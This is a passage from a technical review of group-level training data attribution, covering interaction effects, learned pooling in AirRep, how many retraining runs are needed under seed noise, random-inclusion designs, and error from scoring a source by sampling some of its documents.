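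So strong interactions don't appear in every fine-tuning task, but they can appear in ordinary models. The researchers also trained a simple word-count classifier on AG News, with each of the four topics split into two or three groups. Even when fitted to half of all possible subsets, the linear datamodel had an error of 48% of the variance, compared with 1.4% for a tensor model. This classifier gives the same result every time it is trained on the same data, so none of the error came from seed noise.

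The likely reason is that 57% of all subsets leave out at least one topic entirely. Removing one of three sport groups might do little damage, but removing all three leaves the classifier with no sport articles. This can't happen when only one group is removed. Drawing random halves of the groups can therefore exaggerate the interactions that matter for removing a single site, and subsets that leave out only one or two groups would be a fairer test.

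Zhang and colleagues divided 9,409 arithmetic problems into 25 groups by their two input numbers, and each subset contained about 90% of the groups. They also tested ten robot-control tasks, with seven of them in each subset. The table compares a linear model with their RBF model over five runs.

| Task | Linear | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic formula | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Robot control | 0.76 | 0.80 |

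The researchers call these figures LDS values, although the RBF figures are correlations with the model's direct predictions, not with sums of group scores. Direct prediction did better each time, but the evidence is weak. For each task, they drew 50 subsets and used 40 for fitting, leaving about ten for testing. With ten subsets, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.33. Both models were tested on the same tasks, so some of this noise should cancel in the comparison, but the standard deviation for the RBF model on addition was still 0.12. For robot control, the additive model did well, which left little room for improvement.

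Interactions can also change during training, so two sources that are complementary at one point may be redundant later. *Tensor Network Datamodels* tested this with arithmetic expressions of two to five operators, splitting the examples of each length into random halves. For five-operator expressions, interactions accounted for up to 66% of the variance between subsets during training, but only about 22% at the end. The two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around the time the model learned to solve these expressions, perhaps because it needed enough examples to learn the method, but they were redundant by the end.

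### Learning to combine examples into a group score

Attribution methods could avoid simple addition by learning how to combine examples. AirRep, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, uses a small text encoder to turn each example into a list of numbers. Let $s_i$ be the dot product of the query's list with that of training example $i$. The group score is

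$$\sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}}$$

This is a weighted average that gives more weight to examples with large positive or negative scores. Suppose one document in a group of 1,000 scores 3 and the rest score zero. The ordinary mean is 0.003, but the weighted average is 0.059. If forty documents score 3, the weighted average rises to 1.37, which is 23 times as high, while the ordinary mean becomes 40 times as high.

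To train AirRep, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples. They trained the encoder so that its group scores would rank the subsets correctly for each query. Because retraining is noisy, they ignored pairs of subsets whose results were nearly equal. They then tested AirRep on random subsets of four collections of instructions and conversations. One of the four also supplied training data for AirRep, but the test used different examples.

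AirRep's average LDS was 0.262, compared with 0.185 for the best gradient-based method. To find out where the improvement came from, Sun and colleagues tested simpler versions:

| Version | Average LDS |
|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.077 |
| Encoder trained for attribution, ordinary mean | 0.198 |
| Encoder trained for attribution, weighted average | 0.262 |

Most of the gain came from training the encoder. The weighted average seems to add another 0.064, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the two trained versions have different encoders. Sun and colleagues report that training with the weighted average also produced better representations of individual examples. Adding the weights to the original encoder or to a gradient-based method helped only marginally. A cleaner test would keep the final encoder and replace the weighted average with an ordinary mean,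 without further training.

The random subsets also make this a test of finding a few relevant examples among a thousand, rather than of scoring coherent sources. A more basic limitation for overlapping sources is that the formula weights each example by its relation to the query, not by its relation to the other examples. Forty copies of one page about tides would get the same group score as forty different pages with the same individual scores, even though the model might learn much more from the different pages. The curvature term that Heo and colleagues proposed can distinguish these groups.

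## What reliable group-level retraining costs

Removing each of $k$ groups in turn takes only $k+1$ models if each training condition is run once. Ley and colleagues note that the corresponding count for single examples rises considerably for neural networks, because the tester has to average over repeated runs. Groups also need repeated runs, so $k+1$ is only the number of training conditions. Using fewer conditions makes the results more trustworthy only if each condition gets enough runs.

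### Runs per condition

The earlier formula for detecting a single document's effect applies to groups too, and Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, gives an equivalent one for comparing two models. With the same 80% chance of detection and 5% false alarm rate, an effect $e$ takes about

$$R \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{e}\right)^2$$

runs per condition, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. That is about 16 runs for an effect of one standard deviation and 1,570 for a tenth of one. The formula is slightly optimistic for large effects, because the tester also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs. For an effect of two standard deviations it gives four runs, but a t-test needs six.

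Several of the group-removal experiments trained one model per condition. A comparison between two such models shows the wrong sign 24% of the time if the effect is one standard deviation, and 47% of the time if it is a tenth of a standard deviation.

Ranking groups takes fewer runs than testing each one, because all the removals are compared with the same full-data models, whose noise doesn't affect the order. If the true effects of the groups have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, four runs per group give a reliability of 0.8. If the effects vary only a tenth as much, the same reliability takes 400 runs per group.

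### How the cost grows with the number of groups

Dividing the same corpus into more groups makes each effect smaller, so each condition needs more runs. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and their members' effects all point the same way and add up to $T$ over the whole corpus. Each group then has an effect of $T/k$, and the total number of runs is

$$(k+1)\times 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma k}{T}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{T}\right)^2 k^3$$

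Doubling the number of groups, $k$, would take eight times as much compute. If the members' effects have random signs, a group's typical effect shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Total compute then grows with $k^2$, so doubling $k$ would take four times as much.

Scoring single documents is the case where $k=n$. If a million documents are split equally among 5,000 sites, scoring sites instead of documents takes 200 times fewer conditions. To detect typical effects equally well, it takes 40,000 times fewer training runs if the documents' effects have random signs, and eight million times fewer if they all have the same sign. Grouping therefore helps much more than the count of conditions suggests, but it can still require far too many runs. If each document has a typical effect of 0.001 with a random sign, and reruns have a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical site has an effect of 0.014. Detecting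 that takes about 785 runs per condition, or 3.9 million in all.

Every comparison uses the full-data model, so the tester can cut the total number of training runs by up to half by training that model more often. The best plan gives it $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each removal, which reduces the total for the 5,000 sites to about two million.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Among 100 groups with no effect, about five would pass a test at the 5% significance threshold. Dividing that threshold by 100 prevents most of these false alarms, but keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect then takes 2.4 times as many runs.

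### Including each group in a random half of the runs

Instead of removing one group at a time, the tester can include or leave out every group at random in each run. Half of the $N$ runs contain the astronomy site and half don't, and the same is true of every other site. If a regression accounts for the other groups, the difference between the two halves has variance $4\sigma^2/N$, so

$$N \approx 31.4\left(\frac{\sigma}{e}\right)^2$$

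This total covers all the groups, because every run provides information about every group. The table compares the two designs, starting from ten groups that each have an effect of one standard deviation. The figures for random halves include about one extra run per group, which the regression needs to separate the groups' effects.

| Groups | Same direction, separate removals | Same direction, random halves | Random signs, separate removals | Random signs, random halves |
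|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 173 | 42 | 173 | 42 |
| 100 | 159,000 | 3,240 | 15,900 | 415 |
| 1,000 | 157 million | 315,000 | 1.57 million | 4,140 |

The comparison assumes that the groups' effects are additive and that training on half the groups is as noisy as training on all of them. Interactions between groups would act as extra noise and make a group's effect in a random half differ from its effect in the full corpus.

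Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, found an extreme example of that difference. They added poisoned images to CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly the model gave the wrong label to a test image. Randomly removing up to half of the training data did not change this measurement, so removing any single image from the full dataset had an effect close to zero. The model shifted towards the wrong label as the training subsets grew from about 10% to 50% of the data.

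Lin and colleagues therefore vary the inclusion probability from run to run and estimate the average marginal effect, which is a unit's effect averaged over subsets of different sizes. A unit can be a single example or a whole source, such as a website or a contributing user. They estimate all the effects together using LASSO, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. If only $s$ of $k$ units matter, the required number of runs grows with $s\log k$ instead of $k$. This could help with a question about tides, whose answer probably depends on few of the 5,000 sites, but the saving disappears if many sites have small effects.

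Wang and Jia (*Data Banzhaf*, 2022) recommend a similar design because of seed noise. When they valued CIFAR-10 images using five training seeds, the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values. Their alternative, the Banzhaf value, gives every subset equal weight, which is equivalent to including each unit with a probability of one half. A tester can use the same runs to estimate it for every unit. Wang and Jia prove that, within a broad family of scores that includes leave-one-out and Shapley values, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in measured performance before any two units swap ranks.

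The proof covers only pairs of units whose average effects differ by at least some minimum amount at every subset size. In the poisoning example, the differences nearly vanish once subsets contain more than half the data, so the guaranteed tolerance for noise would be tiny. Even a stable Banzhaf ranking wouldn't show what happens when one source is missing from the full corpus.

A tester can move closer to that question by including each group more often. With inclusion probability $p$, the formula becomes

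$$N \approx \frac{7.85}{p(1-p)}\left(\frac{\sigma}{e}\right)^2$$

For an effect of one standard deviation, this gives 31 runs at $p=0.5$, 87 at 0.9 and 793 at 0.99. If $p$ is set so that one group is missing per run on average, the total is about $7.85\,k$ runs, roughly the same as for well-planned separate removals. The large saving therefore comes from leaving out many groups at once, which also changes the effect being estimated.

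### Seed noise in real comparisons of sources

Comparisons of pretraining corpora show what effect sizes are realistic. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two web corpora by training a model with 400 million parameters on each, using five seeds. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run on the higher-scoring corpus beat every run on the other. The gap is about 3.3 standard deviations, so three runs per corpus would usually have been enough to detect it. But these corpora were entirely different, and removing one source from a corpus might easily have a tenth of that effect, which would take about 140 runs per condition to detect.

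Loss is less noisy than most benchmark scores, but detecting small effects on it still takes many training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, five times for each kind of randomness. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both initialisation and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Fixing one of them would therefore reduce the noise only slightly, although standard deviations from five runs are uncertain by about a third. Detecting the effect of a source that changed the loss by 0.001 would take over 1,000 runs per condition.

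The largest set of repeated comparisons comes from *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), who trained 1,050 language models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three seeds. Four of the corpora are versions of one collection with some sources removed, such as code or Reddit. Only the largest models, with a billion parameters, have three complete runs. For smaller sizes, the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the planned training.

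At a billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs on most tasks was as high as two percentage points for some corpora. At that level of noise, three runs per corpus would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 63 runs per corpus. An average over ten tasks should be less noisy, since some of the errors cancel.

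Models of the same size all trained on the same number of tokens, so the model without Reddit trained on more text from the other sources. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing Reddit with other text, not the effect of training on less text, and running more seeds would not change that.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used 23,000 GPU-hours to train 20 additional billion-parameter models, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. That is about 1,150 GPU-hours per model. At this rate, measuring the effect of removing each of ten sources would take about 200,000 GPU-hours if every effect were one standard deviation, and about 20 million if every effect were a tenth of that. For comparison, all the pretraining in *DataDecide* took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

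### Cheaper substitutes for repeated large runs

Heineman and colleagues suggest estimating noise from how much a benchmark score fluctuates between the last checkpoints of one run. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation explained 82% of the variation in initialisation noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. Measuring it is a good way to find noisy benchmarks before planning an experiment, but it can't replace the repeated runs, because all the checkpoints in a run share a seed and averaging them leaves most of the difference between seeds.

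Choosing a better output to measure may improve reliability more than adding seeds. Heineman and colleagues divide the largest difference between models trained on different corpora by the noise between checkpoints. For one set of mathematics problems, this ratio was about 2 when they counted correct answers and almost 90 when they measured the probability of the correct answer. If seed noise followed the same pattern, measuring probability would require about 2,000 times fewer runs for the same reliability. This favours attribution studies, which usually measure probabilities or losses already.

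Using small models also reduces the cost. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the 25 corpora using models with 150 million parameters, and about 80% of the pairs were in the same order as with the billion-parameter models. That corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.8, but about 60 of the 300 pairs were in a different order. Some of these mismatches come from seed noise in the large models, since three runs don't give an exact ranking. Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to separate this noise from real changes in order between model sizes.

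The result also depends on the benchmark. In tests by Heineman and colleagues, where chance was 50%, small models ordered 93% of pairs correctly on easy science questions, 55% on questions about social situations and 46% on school mathematics. Measuring probabilities instead of accuracy raised the last two figures to 80% and 77%. Magnusson and colleagues got a similar improvement on mathematics only when they also judged the large models by probability.

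Training settings can matter as much as seeds. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 corpora using three seeds. Six of the corpora were versions of the Pile, a large text collection, each with one source removed. For two closely related corpora, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which one did better. This error is systematic, so running more seeds at the same learning rate would confirm the same order.

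With standard learning rates, small models' rankings of the corpora had a correlation below 0.75 with those from a larger model that Wang and colleagues tuned separately for each corpus. With learning rates well below normal, the correlation rose above 0.92 for three kinds of small model and varied less between seeds. However, it was measured across all 23 corpora, some of them very different, so it doesn't show how well small models rank the six removals. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained at such low rates mostly reflects how closely the training text matches the test text. That may be enough to rank corpora by average loss, but it seems less suitable for a question about tides, which a small, barely trained model might fail to answer whichever corpus it was trained on.

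Huang tried to get more precision from each run by correcting its final result with statistics from early in training. Huang trained image classifiers 450 times, with 50 runs for each of nine combinations of network and dataset, and found standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 percentage points. The correction widened the confidence intervals in all nine comparisons with ten runs per model, but narrowed eight of them by 2% to 9% with 50 runs. The largest reduction is equivalent to saving about one run in six. The correction by Vary and colleagues saves more when estimating a linear datamodeling score, but it adjusts a correlation over many subsets and doesn't make the measured effect of any one site more precise.

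### Scoring a source from a few documents

Scoring only some of a group's documents adds another source of error to the group score. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose paying data suppliers partly according to influence functions. They score each source by averaging the influence of up to five representative documents. Even if those documents' scores were exact, choosing different documents might have given a different average.

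Seed noise and document-sampling error need different remedies. The next table shows how well the group score correlates with the group's true mean effect if the tester picks the documents at random. It uses the earlier favourable example of groups of 100 documents, with a signal correlation of 0.10 and a noise correlation of 0.01.

| Documents scored per group | One training run | Unlimited training runs |
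|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All 100 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Scoring every document with one model gives a better group score than scoring five documents with any number of models. Repeating the attribution with new seeds wouldn't reveal the error if the tester scores the same five documents each time. The group scores can become almost perfectly stable around the average for those five documents, which may differ from the average for the whole source. Retraining without the whole source has no document-sampling error, because it removes every document.

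The experiments by Xu and colleagues can't show how serious this error is. They divided 12 training examples from each of three datasets into four sources, so each source contained only about three examples. The model was a regularised logistic regression, so seed noise wasn't a problem.

Influence scores had an average rank correlation of −0.93 with the effect of leaving out each source. The simplest explanation is that the two measures have opposite signs. Xu and colleagues' influence formula gives the change in validation loss when a document gets more weight, so a helpful document has a negative score, whereas their leave-one-out measure is positive for a helpful source. If the code follows the formulas, the two methods rank sources very similarly, and the combined price score, which adds influence with a positive weight, penalises useful sources. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tiny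 dataset and errors in the Hessian may explain the negative correlation, but noise would push it towards zero, and Koh and colleagues found strong positive correlations for the same kind of model.

Xu and colleagues' main positive result is a correlation of 0.99 between leave-one-source-out effects and "realized utility". Both come from the same small model and the same measure of performance, so the paper describes the agreement as a check of internal consistency. It also proposes a 95% confidence interval, which it calls a heuristic, based on how much three valuation methods disagree about a source. Three methods could agree on a value based on five unrepresentative documents, or disagree because they measure different things. The interval doesn't measure how much the value would vary over new samples of documents or, for a neural network, over new seeds. A supplier would need that spread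 to know how uncertain a price was.

### The order of examples inside a group

Even if we measured every group's effect perfectly, we couldn't tell which members caused it. Removing each of 5,000 sites in turn gives 5,000 measurements, but ranking their million pages requires a million scores. Any page scores with the same site totals would fit those measurements equally well.

Suppose a method gets every site's mean exactly right but reverses the scores within each site, so that a page one point above the mean appears one point below it. Its group scores would still be perfect. But in the example with 100 documents per group, about 89% of the variance in true effects lies within groups, so the method's scores for individual documents would have a correlation of −0.78 with their true effects. Retraining on random halves of the sites wouldn't reveal the error, because each site is always included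 or left out as a whole.

Checking the order within a site requires splitting the site into parts. Lin and colleagues extend their design to nested sources, so a tester can estimate the effects of users and of their individual examples together. These smaller effects again require many more runs. If ten parts of a site contribute equally, each has a tenth of the site's effect and needs 100 times as many runs per condition to measure as reliably.
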